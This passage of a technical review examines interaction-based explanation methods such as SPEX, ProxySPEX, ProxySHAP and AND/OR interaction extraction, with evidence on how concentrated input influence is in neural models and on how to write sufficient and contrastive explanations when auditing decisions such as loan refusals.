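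Searching over fewer inputs would also take less computation. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) suggests using units larger than single word fragments, or searching only among a few salient inputs. The second shortcut is adequate for that paper's purpose of estimating how interactions are distributed overall, but it is riskier in an audit. If salience means that an input has a large effect on its own, the search would miss pairs such as x₃ and x₄ that matter only together.

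### How well the stand-ins predict

Kang and colleagues tested the stand-ins on 10,000 new random masks for each case. Faithfulness here is R², the share of variance in the model's outputs that the stand-in predicts. They used DistilBERT, a small language model adapted to classify sentiment, for the movie reviews and a Llama model with three billion parameters for the question-answering tasks.

| Input | Best single-input method | Best other interaction index | SPEX |
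|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | too slow | 0.87 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too slow | 0.71 |
| Questions on several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Questions on several articles, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too slow | 0.63 |
| Questions on one passage, 256–511 words | 0.44 | too slow | 0.48 |

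SPEX beat the single-input methods in every row, though only narrowly in the last. Where pairwise or higher indices were feasible to compute, they did about as well as SPEX. For the longest reviews, SPEX kept an average of only 82 terms, fewer than the number of words, but the stand-in missed 29% of the variance. Many small terms may make up the rest, or the search may have missed some large ones. An auditor can check by raising b. If faithfulness rises substantially, the search was at least partly responsible for the missing variance.

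SHAP did far worse than the other single-input methods, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews. Always predicting the average would score 0. SHAP scores are meant to add up to the output for the complete input, not to predict outputs for random masks, so this result does not mean they were miscalculated.

The clearest evidence that SPEX can identify a real interaction comes from an experiment that did not rely on masking. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SPEX attributed this partly to a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". A follow-up, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley"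 with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero. An auditor can check any reported interaction this way, by changing its inputs separately and then together.

Most of the output from SPEX is harder to use than this example suggests. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) judge explanation methods on five levels of evidence. They rate SPEX as partly meeting three and not addressing two, a modest rating given that Yu is one of its developers. They note that people find complex combinations of words hard to interpret, and that researchers have tried the method on only a handful of data sets. In the task with several articles, the annotators had marked which sentences were needed for the answer, but not how those sentences combined. Agreement with their labels therefore shows that SPEX found the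 right sentences, but is weaker evidence that it found the right interactions.

### Fitting trees to masked outputs

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large or expensive model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number by fitting a second model to the masked outputs:

1. Mask each input with probability one half, and run the model on a few thousand such masks.
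2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks. Each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest.
4. Optionally, re-estimate the coefficients that remain by regression on the original outputs.

Step 3 is straightforward because a tree is already a set of if-then rules. At each split, a term's coefficient is the average of its coefficients in the two branches. Half their difference is the coefficient of that term combined with the input at the split. In the "never fails" example, a tree might split first on "never". The coefficient of "fails" is 2.5 in the branch that keeps "never" and −1.5 in the other. The average, 0.5, is the separate effect of "fails", and half the difference, 2, is the interaction.

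Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. On the same tasks, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for the sentiment model and fivefold for the captioning model, because training the trees also takes time.

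The tenfold reduction in runs may not hold for every input length. Butler and colleagues used a rule of thumb of between 2 and 8 times n·log₂ n masks, which grows faster with n than the number of runs SPEX needs. For 1,000 inputs, the low end of that range is about 20,000 runs, nearly half as many as SPEX used.

Some tasks do not require estimating interactions. The same methods can search for important parts inside a language model, such as attention heads, by switching them off instead of masking words. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates only separate effects. With 300 runs, it did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 at finding the heads a Llama model used for mathematics, and it searched all 1,024 heads while ProxySPEX searched 96. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProxySPEX, whose developers used 5,000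 runs in similar experiments. Still, an auditor should first fit a model with only separate effects. If that model's faithfulness is already high, a method that needs more computation will find little interaction in those masks.

### Whether large interactions leave traces

ProxySPEX depends on hierarchy, the assumption that when an interaction is large, the terms for some of its parts are large too. This assumption resembles the principle of effect heredity from industrial experiments. Trees need a similar assumption because they choose one split at a time, based on how much it reduces the error.

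Suppose the output is x₁·x₂·x₃ and the other 997 inputs are irrelevant. Whichever input the tree splits on first, both branches average zero, so none of the 1,000 possible splits reduces the error. After a split on x₁, no second split reduces it either. A split on x₃ helps only in a branch that has already split on x₁ and x₂. Chance differences in the sample would determine those earlier splits, which would rarely be on x₁ and x₂.

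Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness with an artificial function made only of ten random five-way parity terms. Boosted trees predicted it poorly but did much better than the alternatives on a function that also contained every lower-order term. SPEX does not need hierarchy, because a three-way term has its own pattern of signs whether or not its parts matter separately.

Their evidence that language models are hierarchical is based on 20 samples from the sentiment and captioning tasks. They ran SPEX until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9, then took the largest terms and removed one input at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the smaller terms produced from each large term were also among the largest.

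This figure may overstate the strength of the hierarchy. Removing the input from a single-input term leaves the constant, which is usually among the largest terms, so these terms score 100% almost automatically. If 60% of the terms were single inputs and the rest were pairs with only one important member, the average would still be 80%. A second measure, more relevant to trees, is how often an interaction can be built up one input at a time with every intermediate term among the largest. It was close to 100%, which supports the method well on these two tasks. But the fits could have left up to 10% of the variance unexplained, and any interactions without traces could be in that part. We don't yet know whether credit models or other language tasks have the same structure.

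### Newer methods from 2026

The main successor so far is ProxySHAP, from Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It also trains boosted trees on masked outputs, but it calculates interaction indices from them by a faster route that remains practical for deep trees. It can then estimate what the trees missed:

index of the model = index of the trees + index of (model − trees)

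The first part is exact. The second is estimated from the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions, and with enough runs it removes the error caused by an imperfect fit.

Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP was generally more accurate than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier method that is accurate but needs many runs. It worked with more than 1,000 inputs. The correction is useful in fewer cases because its variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs, where k is the size of the interaction. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For triples among 1,000 inputs, that means far more than a million runs. The correction could in principle recover a three-way parity that the trees had missed, but an auditor could seldom do that many runs.

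Some comparisons also favor trees. In many of the tabular tests, the model being explained was itself a set of boosted trees, and for larger tables exact answers were available only for such models. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on language, image and other non-tree models.

### When a missed interaction shows

A short list of interactions is weak evidence that a model has few of them, because these methods produce short lists by design. SPEX searches for terms in only 768 sums, and ProxySPEX discards all but the largest coefficients. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the interactions are not sparse. The evidence for sparsity is therefore the stand-in's faithfulness on masks that the search did not use.

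That test detects many failures. For example, if the output were a three-way parity and the trees had failed to fit it, R² on fresh masks would be about zero. The auditor could then try SPEX. If SPEX succeeded, the interactions were sparse but not hierarchical. If SPEX also failed, even with larger b and t, the likely explanations would be many small terms, interactions among many inputs, or an output too noisy to predict.

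High faithfulness is less conclusive. Suppose a model adds 3 points to its score when ten particular words all appear, and the rest of its output has a variance of 1. Random masks keep all ten words only once in 1,024 times, so this interaction accounts for less than 1% of the variance. A stand-in that missed it could still have an R² of 0.99. But the original text contains all ten words, so the stand-in would be off by 3 points on the text it was meant to explain.

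SPEX is unlikely to find a rule that applies only when ten particular words are all present. The rule's parity form has 1,024 equally small coefficients, one for each subset of the ten words, so none stands out. ProxySPEX would have few examples to learn from, because all ten words would be present in only about five of 5,000 masks.

The auditor should therefore compare the stand-in with the model on the complete input and on masks that hide only a few words. If each word has a 5% chance of being masked, all ten remain in 60% of the masks. Thies and colleagues' usual sampling method also helps. It chooses how many inputs to keep, with every number equally likely, and then chooses which ones, so all ten words remain in one mask out of 11. This method does not mask the inputs independently, so the squared coefficients are no longer variance shares. The auditor should therefore report the two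 sets of results separately.

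## How concentrated input influence is in large neural models

Language models and image classifiers are among the hardest systems to explain because they have many inputs and can combine them in many ways. They would be much easier to explain if a few inputs determined each output. The best evidence supports the narrower claim that when researchers mask and unmask about ten words or image patches they have chosen from one case, a few dozen combinations of those ten usually account for almost all the changes in output. This doesn't show whether only a few of the ten matter, or whether the same ones would matter in another case.

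### AND and OR interactions

Most of this evidence comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which describes a model's output with terms that work like simple rules. An AND interaction adds a fixed amount to the output if every input in a set is present. An OR interaction adds its amount if at least one input in the set is present. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, build a stand-in for the model from these terms:

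h(m) = b + Σ A(S)·[every input in S is kept] + Σ O(S)·[at least one input in S is kept]

Here m is a mask, b is a constant, A(S) and O(S) are the sizes of the effects, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

With AND terms alone, an analyst can calculate each effect directly. The effect of a set is the output when only that set is kept, minus the constant and the effects of all the smaller sets inside it. In the earlier "never fails" example, the score was +1 with both words masked, −2 with either word alone and +3 with both. Each word therefore has an effect of −3, and the pair has a joint effect of 8, as calculated earlier. These effects are arguably closer to how a reader understands the phrase than those in the parity form, which gave each word a small positive effect.

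OR terms are useful when inputs can stand in for one another. Suppose the word "boring" or "disappointing" alone lowers a review's score by 2 points, and both together also lower it by 2. A single OR term of −2 describes this, while the AND form needs a term of −2 for each word and +2 for the pair. With ten such words, the AND form would need 1,023 terms.

The number of interactions in a model therefore depends partly on how the analyst writes them. The table compares three simple functions of ten inputs.

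| The model adds a point if | AND terms | Parity terms |
|---|---|---|
| all ten inputs are present | 1 | 1,024 |
| at least one input is present | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| an odd number of inputs are present | 1,023 | 2 |

SPEX and ProxySPEX, the search methods described earlier, count parity terms, so their results and those of Zhang's group are not directly comparable.

### A few dozen interactions among ten inputs

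Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, language models of up to about 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and a classifier of 3D shapes on 100 motorbikes. They chose ten inputs from each image or sentence, divided each motorbike into nine parts, and ran the model on every combination of masked inputs (1,024 for each image or sentence). They measured the output as log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct category or of the model's predicted next word. They then looked for the AND and OR effects with the smallest total size that matched the output for every masking to within a small tolerance.

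Ten inputs allow about 2,048 AND and OR interactions. On average, between 10.2 and 79.1 of these were salient, meaning larger than the tolerance, depending on the model. The number did not change much with model size. A stand-in that used only the 100 largest interactions predicted the masked outputs with an R² of 0.997.

The stand-in needed few terms to match the models, so the models were much simpler than an arbitrary function of ten masks. With every interaction available, it could have matched any such function. As a rough benchmark, if a model's 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, the 100 largest parity terms would account for only about 43% of their variance.

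The small number of salient interactions is less impressive because it follows partly from the threshold. The effects must add up to the difference between the output for the complete input and the output with all ten inputs masked. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 2% of the average size of this difference, so if no effects canceled, at most about 50 could exceed it in a typical case. The same arithmetic limits how many inputs can each account for a large share of the variance.

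Using log odds probably also makes the model look simpler. Hoyt and Owen found that a digit classifier looked far more complicated when they studied its probabilities instead of its raw scores. An auditor who studies the probability of approval, or the decision itself, may therefore find more interactions than these figures suggest.

### Conditions that guarantee sparsity

Two theorems explain why such short lists might be common. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved the earlier one for AND interactions under three conditions:

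1. No interaction involves more than M inputs, where M is smaller than the total number n.
2. The model's average confidence never falls as more inputs become visible.
3. Confidence does not collapse when some inputs are masked. If an analyst keeps a fraction q of the inputs, the average gain in confidence over a fully masked case is at least qᵖ times the full gain, for some constant p.

In their tests, p was around 0.9 to 1.5. At 1.5, keeping half the inputs preserves at least 35% of the gain.

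The proof relies on averages. Let u(m) be the average gain in output over all masked versions that keep exactly m inputs. An interaction among k inputs is active in a known fraction of those versions, so

u(m) = Σₖ [C(m, k) / C(n, k)]·Aₖ

where Aₖ is the sum of all the effects that involve k inputs and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The averages u(1) to u(n) therefore determine every Aₖ. If they rise steadily, no Aₖ can be very large. And if the effects in Aₖ mostly have the same sign, only a limited number can exceed a given threshold.

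Cancellation weakens the theorem's limit. If the average output rises in a straight line as more inputs become visible, A₁ accounts for the whole rise and every other Aₖ is zero. A model without interactions would produce this pattern, but so would a model with hundreds of large interactions whose positive and negative effects cancel. The theorem allows for this by dividing its limit by η, the share of the effects that does not cancel, so the limit becomes very loose as η approaches zero.

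Zhang and colleagues' newer theorem keeps the condition that average confidence rises, but replaces the other two with a smoothness condition, which requires that the gain from showing one more input not change abruptly. They measured η instead of deriving it. It averaged 0.376 in language models, where it was above 0.1 in 96.6% of cases, and 0.247 in image classifiers, where it was above 0.1 in 86.9% of cases. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit in most of the cases they examined, but an auditor would have to measure η again for a different model.

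Real models mostly satisfy the average-confidence condition. Ren and colleagues tested three language models, the largest with seven billion parameters, on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each. Average confidence rose at every step in 85% to 90% of the sentences. The models had about 30 to 50 salient interactions per sentence, well below the theoretical limits of about 180 to 290. Sentences that did not meet the condition had more interactions on average, between 43 and 80, but still a small fraction of the 1,024 possible.

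Even a simple phrase can break the condition. In the "never fails" example, the average score falls from +1 with no words visible to −2 with one, then rises to +3 with two. Ren and colleagues also list functions with no short description in AND terms, including one whose output depends on whether the number of visible inputs is odd. They consider such tasks untypical of classification, which is probably fair for photographs. An auditor can't assume the same of a deployed scoring rule, but can check the condition directly by plotting average output against the number of visible inputs.

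### Replications and unstable lists

Later studies have found similar numbers of interactions in other models. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, put the usual number at 50 to 150 per prompt. They also compared the interactions that different language models used to predict the same word. The interactions the models shared tended to involve fewer words and mostly pushed the prediction in the same direction. Those found in only one model were more complicated, and their effects largely canceled each other out.

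This suggests that models share a core of simple patterns, which would make them easier to explain. But Lou and colleagues' work comes from Zhang's group, so it is not an independent replication. The most comparable outside evidence is from SPEX, which also found short formulas but was much less accurate on long inputs. Its R² was 0.71 for movie reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, compared with 0.997 for ten chosen inputs. Part of the gap may be because influence is more spread out when nobody has narrowed down the inputs first.

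In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models, including one with 72 billion parameters. They treated the words of multiple-choice questions and their options as inputs and found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely matched the models' outputs. One example, about which of four animals does not lay eggs, has 13 words in the question and options. These allow 16,384 interactions, so even 3% is about 490.

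The researchers then made trivial changes to the rest of the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In the egg example, the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When a formatting change altered the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions changed sign, and fewer than 7% kept their sign and approximate size. Most salient interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

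Larger models were more stable, but their lists were still not dependable. Qin and colleagues' measure of instability divides the change in an effect by the average of its sizes before and after, so it runs from 0 for no change to 2 for a reversal or a disappearance. The most stable model, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 1.27, the same value as for an effect that shrank by 78%. The measure weights small and large interactions equally, which makes the lists look less stable than they would if it emphasized the strongest effects. Still, an explanation that names particular combinations of words may no longer hold after a change of capitalization elsewhere in the prompt.

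Some of the instability may come from the extraction method. AND and OR terms overlap, so the same outputs can have several short descriptions. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) searched twice for the 100 strongest interactions in one small language model's response to one sentence, changing only the starting point of the search. The two lists overlapped by 21%. They responded by looking for interactions that several models share, which makes the list more consistent. This is a questionable remedy for an auditor, because a discriminatory rule might well be peculiar to the model under audit.

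Further training also changes the list of interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* found that fine-tuning, which adapts a language model to a particular task, first removed many complicated interactions and later added others. A list made before fine-tuning would therefore be a poor guide to the model a company deploys afterwards.

### What the choice of ten inputs leaves out

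None of these studies measured whether a few inputs dominate. A model with ten separate effects and no interactions would have a very short list, yet it would use all ten inputs. A list of 79 interactions might also involve every input. The evidence suggests that influence is concentrated in a limited number of input combinations, but it does not show that the truncation dimension is low.

The researchers also shortened the list of inputs before testing how concentrated their influence was. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks and took the ten with the strongest average activation. The other 15 stayed visible in every masked version, so their influence could not appear in the results. For text, the researchers picked out meaningful words and phrases by hand. Shortening the list made the calculation feasible, because masking every combination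 of all 25 blocks would take about 34 million runs per image.

A few dozen interactions is far fewer than 2,048 but still makes a long explanation. An applicant who asked why a model refused a loan would learn little from a list of 50 weighted combinations of ten phrases, some raising the score and others lowering it. The list would also be longer than the ten phrases themselves, which are the simplest complete description of the inputs.

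Another difficulty is that masking produces text unlike anything people write. Zhang and colleagues replaced a word's internal representation with a fixed vector meant to carry no information. The 1,024 masked versions were missing five of the ten chosen phrases on average, and only 56 versions, about 5%, kept at least eight. The R² of 0.997 therefore mostly describes how the model behaves on damaged text. The model may be responding to cases that will never occur, like the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example. Replacing words with plausible alternatives is a better final check on any interaction that matters to an audit, and it also works on commercial models whose internal representations an outsider can't change.

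### One short list per case, or one for everybody

Even if only two inputs determine the score in each case, there may be no short list of inputs that explains the scores across the whole population. Suppose a lender's model takes the applicant's trade and 500 yes-or-no inputs. There are 500 equally common trades, and the model uses a different yes-or-no input for each one, such as whether a taxi driver has a license or a farmer has water rights. The inputs are independent, and each yes-or-no input is equally likely to be yes or no. In any one case, only the trade and one other input can affect the score, so the local explanation is very short. Across all applicants, trade has a total index of almost 1, while each of the other inputs has a total index of 0.2%. A list of trade and nine other inputs would leave 98% of the variance unexplained, because it would omit the relevant input for 491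 of the 500 trades.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the lists from different cases overlap. They took 50 photographs of people wearing glasses and divided each face into nine parts, including the eyes, nose and hair. They then listed the 100 interactions that were most often salient. On average, these covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a photograph. A similar list for 100 motorbikes, each divided into parts such as the seat and front wheel, covered 68.7%.

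These figures show considerable overlap. Nine parts allow about 1,000 interactions, so a random selection of 100 would cover only about 10%. But the test was easy. All the cases belonged to one class, the researchers had labeled corresponding parts in every case, and the list and the test seem to have come from the same photographs. The figures are also counts of interactions, not measures of how much variance those interactions explain. Even under these conditions, 17% of the salient interactions for faces and 31% for motorbikes were missing from a list of 100.

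Free text has no such corresponding parts. The seventh word of one loan application is unrelated to the seventh word of another, so an auditor would first have to group phrases by meaning, for example by treating every mention of overdue debt as one input. The resulting list would depend on how the auditor defined the groups. A credit model with named columns avoids this problem because income is the same input for every applicant. Its auditor can measure the unexplained share across the population directly, without relying on evidence from language models.

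### Few passages in a long context

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite in 2024 to estimate which passages a language model used when answering a question about supplied documents. The method removes random sets of sentences and records how likely the model is to give its original answer without them. It then fits a linear formula to the results, with a penalty that pushes most sentences' weights to zero. If few sentences matter, the method needs far fewer runs than there are sentences.

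Like SPEX, this method produces a short list by design, so an auditor has to test the formula on fresh masks. In the earlier tests on questions that required several articles, formulas with a separate weight for each sentence predicted at most about half of the variance. This makes sense because a question that needs facts from two articles depends on both passages together, and each may be of little use alone.

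In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much recent text a model needs to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They took predictions that were correct and confident with the full text, then searched for the shortest stretch immediately before the predicted token that still gave a correct and confident prediction. In long documents, including government reports and book chapters, the last 96 of up to 7,000 available tokens were enough for 75% to 80% of the predictions.

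This is strong evidence that most predictions are local, but an audit usually concerns a few specific predictions. Many tokens complete a familiar phrase, while the word "refused" in a lending decision may depend on something pages earlier. Vakilian and colleagues also ran a stricter test that required the shorter text to reproduce the model's probabilities for all the likely next tokens. Predictions then needed more context, and some, especially in the shorter documents, needed almost all of it. An auditor can run a similar test on the token that states the decision. If the probabilities change substantially when the model sees only the last 32 tokens, the decision depends on earlier text, although the test does not show which part.

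Research on making models faster also suggests that a small part of a long context is enough. Models combine information from earlier tokens through attention, which gives each token a weight. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, tested 20 models while restricting attention to the highest-weighted tokens. The larger models kept nearly their full scores on many tasks with only one token in 50. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters did so on long-document questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Small models of the standard design did worse, and the score of one with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 60 to 38.

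This does not amount to a short list of decisive inputs. One-fiftieth of a 128,000-token context is still about 2,600 tokens. The selection is also made again for each new token and each attention head, so a whole answer may draw on far more of the context. The restriction applied only while the models were generating text. They had already processed the prompt with full attention, so the stored representation of one token could contain information from many others. A similar test score also does not mean the model gave the same answers for the same reasons.

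Joshi and colleagues also argue that full attention must lose information, because it compresses weights for a very large number of tokens into a fixed-length vector. That is true, but a model can lose information without ignoring any inputs. For example, the average of a million numbers is a single number that depends equally on all of them.

### Why transformers favor simple functions

Theory gives some reason to expect simple interactions in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin studied sensitivity, the average number of inputs, over all cases, that would each change the output if flipped alone. They proved that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function of a long input, small changes to its parameters stop it from computing that function. Training is therefore unlikely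 to find such a function or stay near it. This helps explain why transformers have trouble learning parity, where flipping any input changes the answer.

Abbe and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023). Using proofs and experiments, they found that when more than one function fits the training data equally well, several kinds of network, including some transformers, tend to learn the one whose interactions involve fewer inputs. For example, if x₂ is always +1 in the training data, x₁ and x₁·x₂ fit the data equally well but differ when x₂ is −1. These networks tend to learn x₁.

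Both results concern how many inputs interact at a time, not how many matter in total. For a yes-or-no output with even odds and independent inputs, sensitivity equals the sum of the total indices, which is also the mean dimension. A majority vote among 1,001 inputs has a sensitivity of about 25, compared with 1,001 for parity, so the majority vote is much easier for a transformer to learn. But every vote counts equally, and knowing ten of them hardly helps to predict the result. A bias toward simple functions therefore makes low-order interactions more likely without making it more likely that a few inputs dominate.

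### Sparsity inside the model

Whether influence is concentrated in a model's internal parts is a separate question, because a model might use all its neurons to process a single decisive word. The evidence is mixed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons for each token but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) found no evidence of pervasive sparse computation in language models, while *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) found that about a thousandth of a model was enough to recover its most likely next tokens, though not its full output. Anthropic's interpretability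 team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it now gives more priority to work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, partly because researchers increasingly need interpretability to investigate misbehavior by current models. An auditor should not count on having a complete internal account of a leading model to determine which inputs it relies on.

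### Larger models and longer inputs

These measurements cover models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and far fewer inputs than long documents contain. Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to about 14 billion parameters, and Qin and colleagues up to 72 billion. Interaction searches have been tested on inputs of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 words, but Joshi and colleagues note that a 50-page document can contain 33,000 tokens and a system prompt up to 160,000. By the formula given earlier, if each token were an input, SPEX would need about 58,000 runs of the model to explain one answer about the 50-page document, and the model would have to read about 1.9 billion tokens in total.

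Some trends suggest that concentration will persist in larger models. The number of salient interactions was fairly constant between half a billion and 14 billion parameters, the interactions in larger models were less sensitive to formatting, and restricting attention harmed larger models less. It is less safe to extrapolate to longer inputs than to larger models. Joshi and colleagues expected a smaller fraction of the context to be enough as the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, but they found no such pattern, so the number of tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to the length.

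Current models also read their own earlier output. In Joshi and colleagues' mathematics tests, the model wrote about 25,000 tokens per problem. Suppose a lending assistant writes several pages of reasoning that end with "the application should therefore be refused", and then gives its decision. If an auditor masked words in the application but left the reasoning in place, the decision would probably stay the same, and a search for decisive inputs would identify the last sentence of that reasoning. The auditor has to alter the application and let the model write new reasoning each time. Even then, the written reasoning may omit something that affected the decision. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps.

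Writing new reasoning also makes the output vary from run to run, which is a serious problem for measuring interactions. Calculating an AND interaction among k inputs means adding and subtracting 2ᵏ outputs. Ren and colleagues note that independent noise in those outputs makes the variance of the result 2ᵏ times that of a single output. For a five-way interaction, the auditor would need to average 32 runs of every masked version to reduce the variance to that of a single output. With too few runs, a model that depends on only a few inputs could appear to have hundreds of interactions.

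## Writing a short explanation and testing it

After finding the decisive inputs, an auditor still has to write an explanation that a refused applicant can use, such as "you were refused because of your low income and high debt". Unlike a ranking of inputs, this explanation implies that low income and high debt were enough to get this applicant refused.

### A refusal that the top two inputs do not explain

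Suppose a lender asks about income, debt, length of employment, missed payments and whether the applicant has a guarantor. It decides as follows:

1. Refuse anyone who has recently missed a payment and has no guarantor.
2. Approve anyone else who has a high income, low debt, or both a long-held job and a guarantor.
3. Refuse everyone who remains.

One applicant in ten has missed a payment. Each of the other four answers is favorable for half the applicants, and all five answers are independent. The total indices for the decision are 0.50 for income, 0.50 for debt, 0.29 for the guarantor, 0.19 for missed payments and 0.18 for employment.

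Consider an applicant with the unfavorable answer to every question. Her missed payment and lack of a guarantor are together enough for a refusal, whatever her other answers are. Her income and debt are not, because the lender approves people with the same income and debt if they have a long-held job and a guarantor. Yet an analyst would naturally name income and debt as the reasons, since they top the ranking. The missed payment and lack of a guarantor rank lower because few applicants have missed a payment. An input that rarely takes its harmful value has little influence across the population, even if it helps decide every case in which it does.

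### When the listed inputs are enough

A sufficient subset is a set of inputs that, held fixed, keeps the model's decision the same. How strong this claim is depends on what happens to the other inputs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three versions:

- Against a fixed filler, the decision stays the same when one chosen set of values replaces all the other inputs.
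- With a stated probability, it stays the same in at least a given share of cases when the other values come from some population. In symbols, Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ 1 − δ, where x is the applicant, z is a random case that shares the applicant's values for the inputs in S, and δ is the tolerated failure rate.
- Against every alternative, it stays the same whatever values the other inputs take.

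The table applies these tests to the refused applicant. The filler is a person with a high income, low debt, a short period of employment, no missed payments and no guarantor.

| Inputs held fixed | Refused with this filler | Chance of refusal | Refused in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | Yes | 75% | No |
| Missed payment, no guarantor | Yes | 100% | Yes |
| Low income, high debt, short employment | Yes | 100% | Yes |

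Income and debt pass the first test only because of the filler. If the filler included a long-held job and a guarantor, income and debt would fail. A lender who wants a particular explanation to pass can often find a filler that allows it, so an auditor should choose the filler before seeing the results.

The third test is the strictest when "every alternative" means every possible value. Image researchers usually allow only small changes to each pixel, and a subset can pass this weaker version and still fail the first test. Bassan and colleagues tried Anchors, a popular method for finding sufficient subsets, on handwritten digits. With the selected pixels held fixed, the classification stayed the same in 97.5% of cases when the other pixels changed slightly, but in only 16% when they were set to zero.

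The probability test has a different weakness when inputs are correlated. In the earlier example, 99.5% of each income group lived in its usual postcode, so a southern postcode would be "sufficient" for a low score with a probability of 99.5%, even though the model ignored postcode. An auditor should therefore confirm that the model uses each listed input before presenting it as a reason.

### What would have changed the decision

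Another kind of explanation lists changes that would have reversed the decision. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call a set of inputs a contrastive reason if changing only those inputs can change the decision.

No single change would have helped the refused applicant. Five pairs of changes would have:

- a guarantor, together with a high income, low debt or a long-held job
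- no missed payment, together with a high income or low debt

A set of changes can reverse a decision only if it alters at least one input in every fully sufficient subset, because any such subset left untouched still guarantees the original decision. For example, finding a guarantor removes one sufficient reason for refusal, but an applicant with low income, high debt and short employment would still be refused, because those three together are also sufficient.

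A statement can therefore be true, short and sufficient but still lead someone to make a useless change. The applicant might read "missed payment and no guarantor", find a guarantor, apply again and be refused again. If the purpose is to help her get a loan, the lender should name a complete set of changes, preferably one she can make, since she cannot undo the missed payment.

### How hard it is to find the shortest reason

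With five inputs, an analyst can find the smallest sufficient subset by checking all 32 subsets. For neural networks in general, every known method for finding it requires a search that can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved how hard each version of the problem is for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

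The problem is NP-complete when the filler is fixed. There may be a huge number of subsets to consider, but checking each one takes a single run of the model. If the decision must hold for every alternative, the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which is widely believed to be harder. Each check then requires a difficult search for values of the other inputs that would change the decision. The version with a stated probability is also believed to be harder than NP-complete, because each check involves weighing all the possible cases.

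The problem stays hard even if a somewhat longer list is acceptable. With n inputs, guaranteeing a list within a factor of roughly √n of the shortest is as hard as the original problem for the strict version. For the other two versions, guaranteeing even a factor slightly better than n is NP-hard, although that guarantee would be almost worthless because listing every input already achieves a factor of n.

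These are worst-case results for lists of any length, and an auditor often needs only a short one. A model with 40 inputs has 102,090 subsets of between one and four inputs. If the model is fast, the auditor can test them all against random alternatives and discard most after a few runs. It is still hard to prove that no alternative would change the decision.

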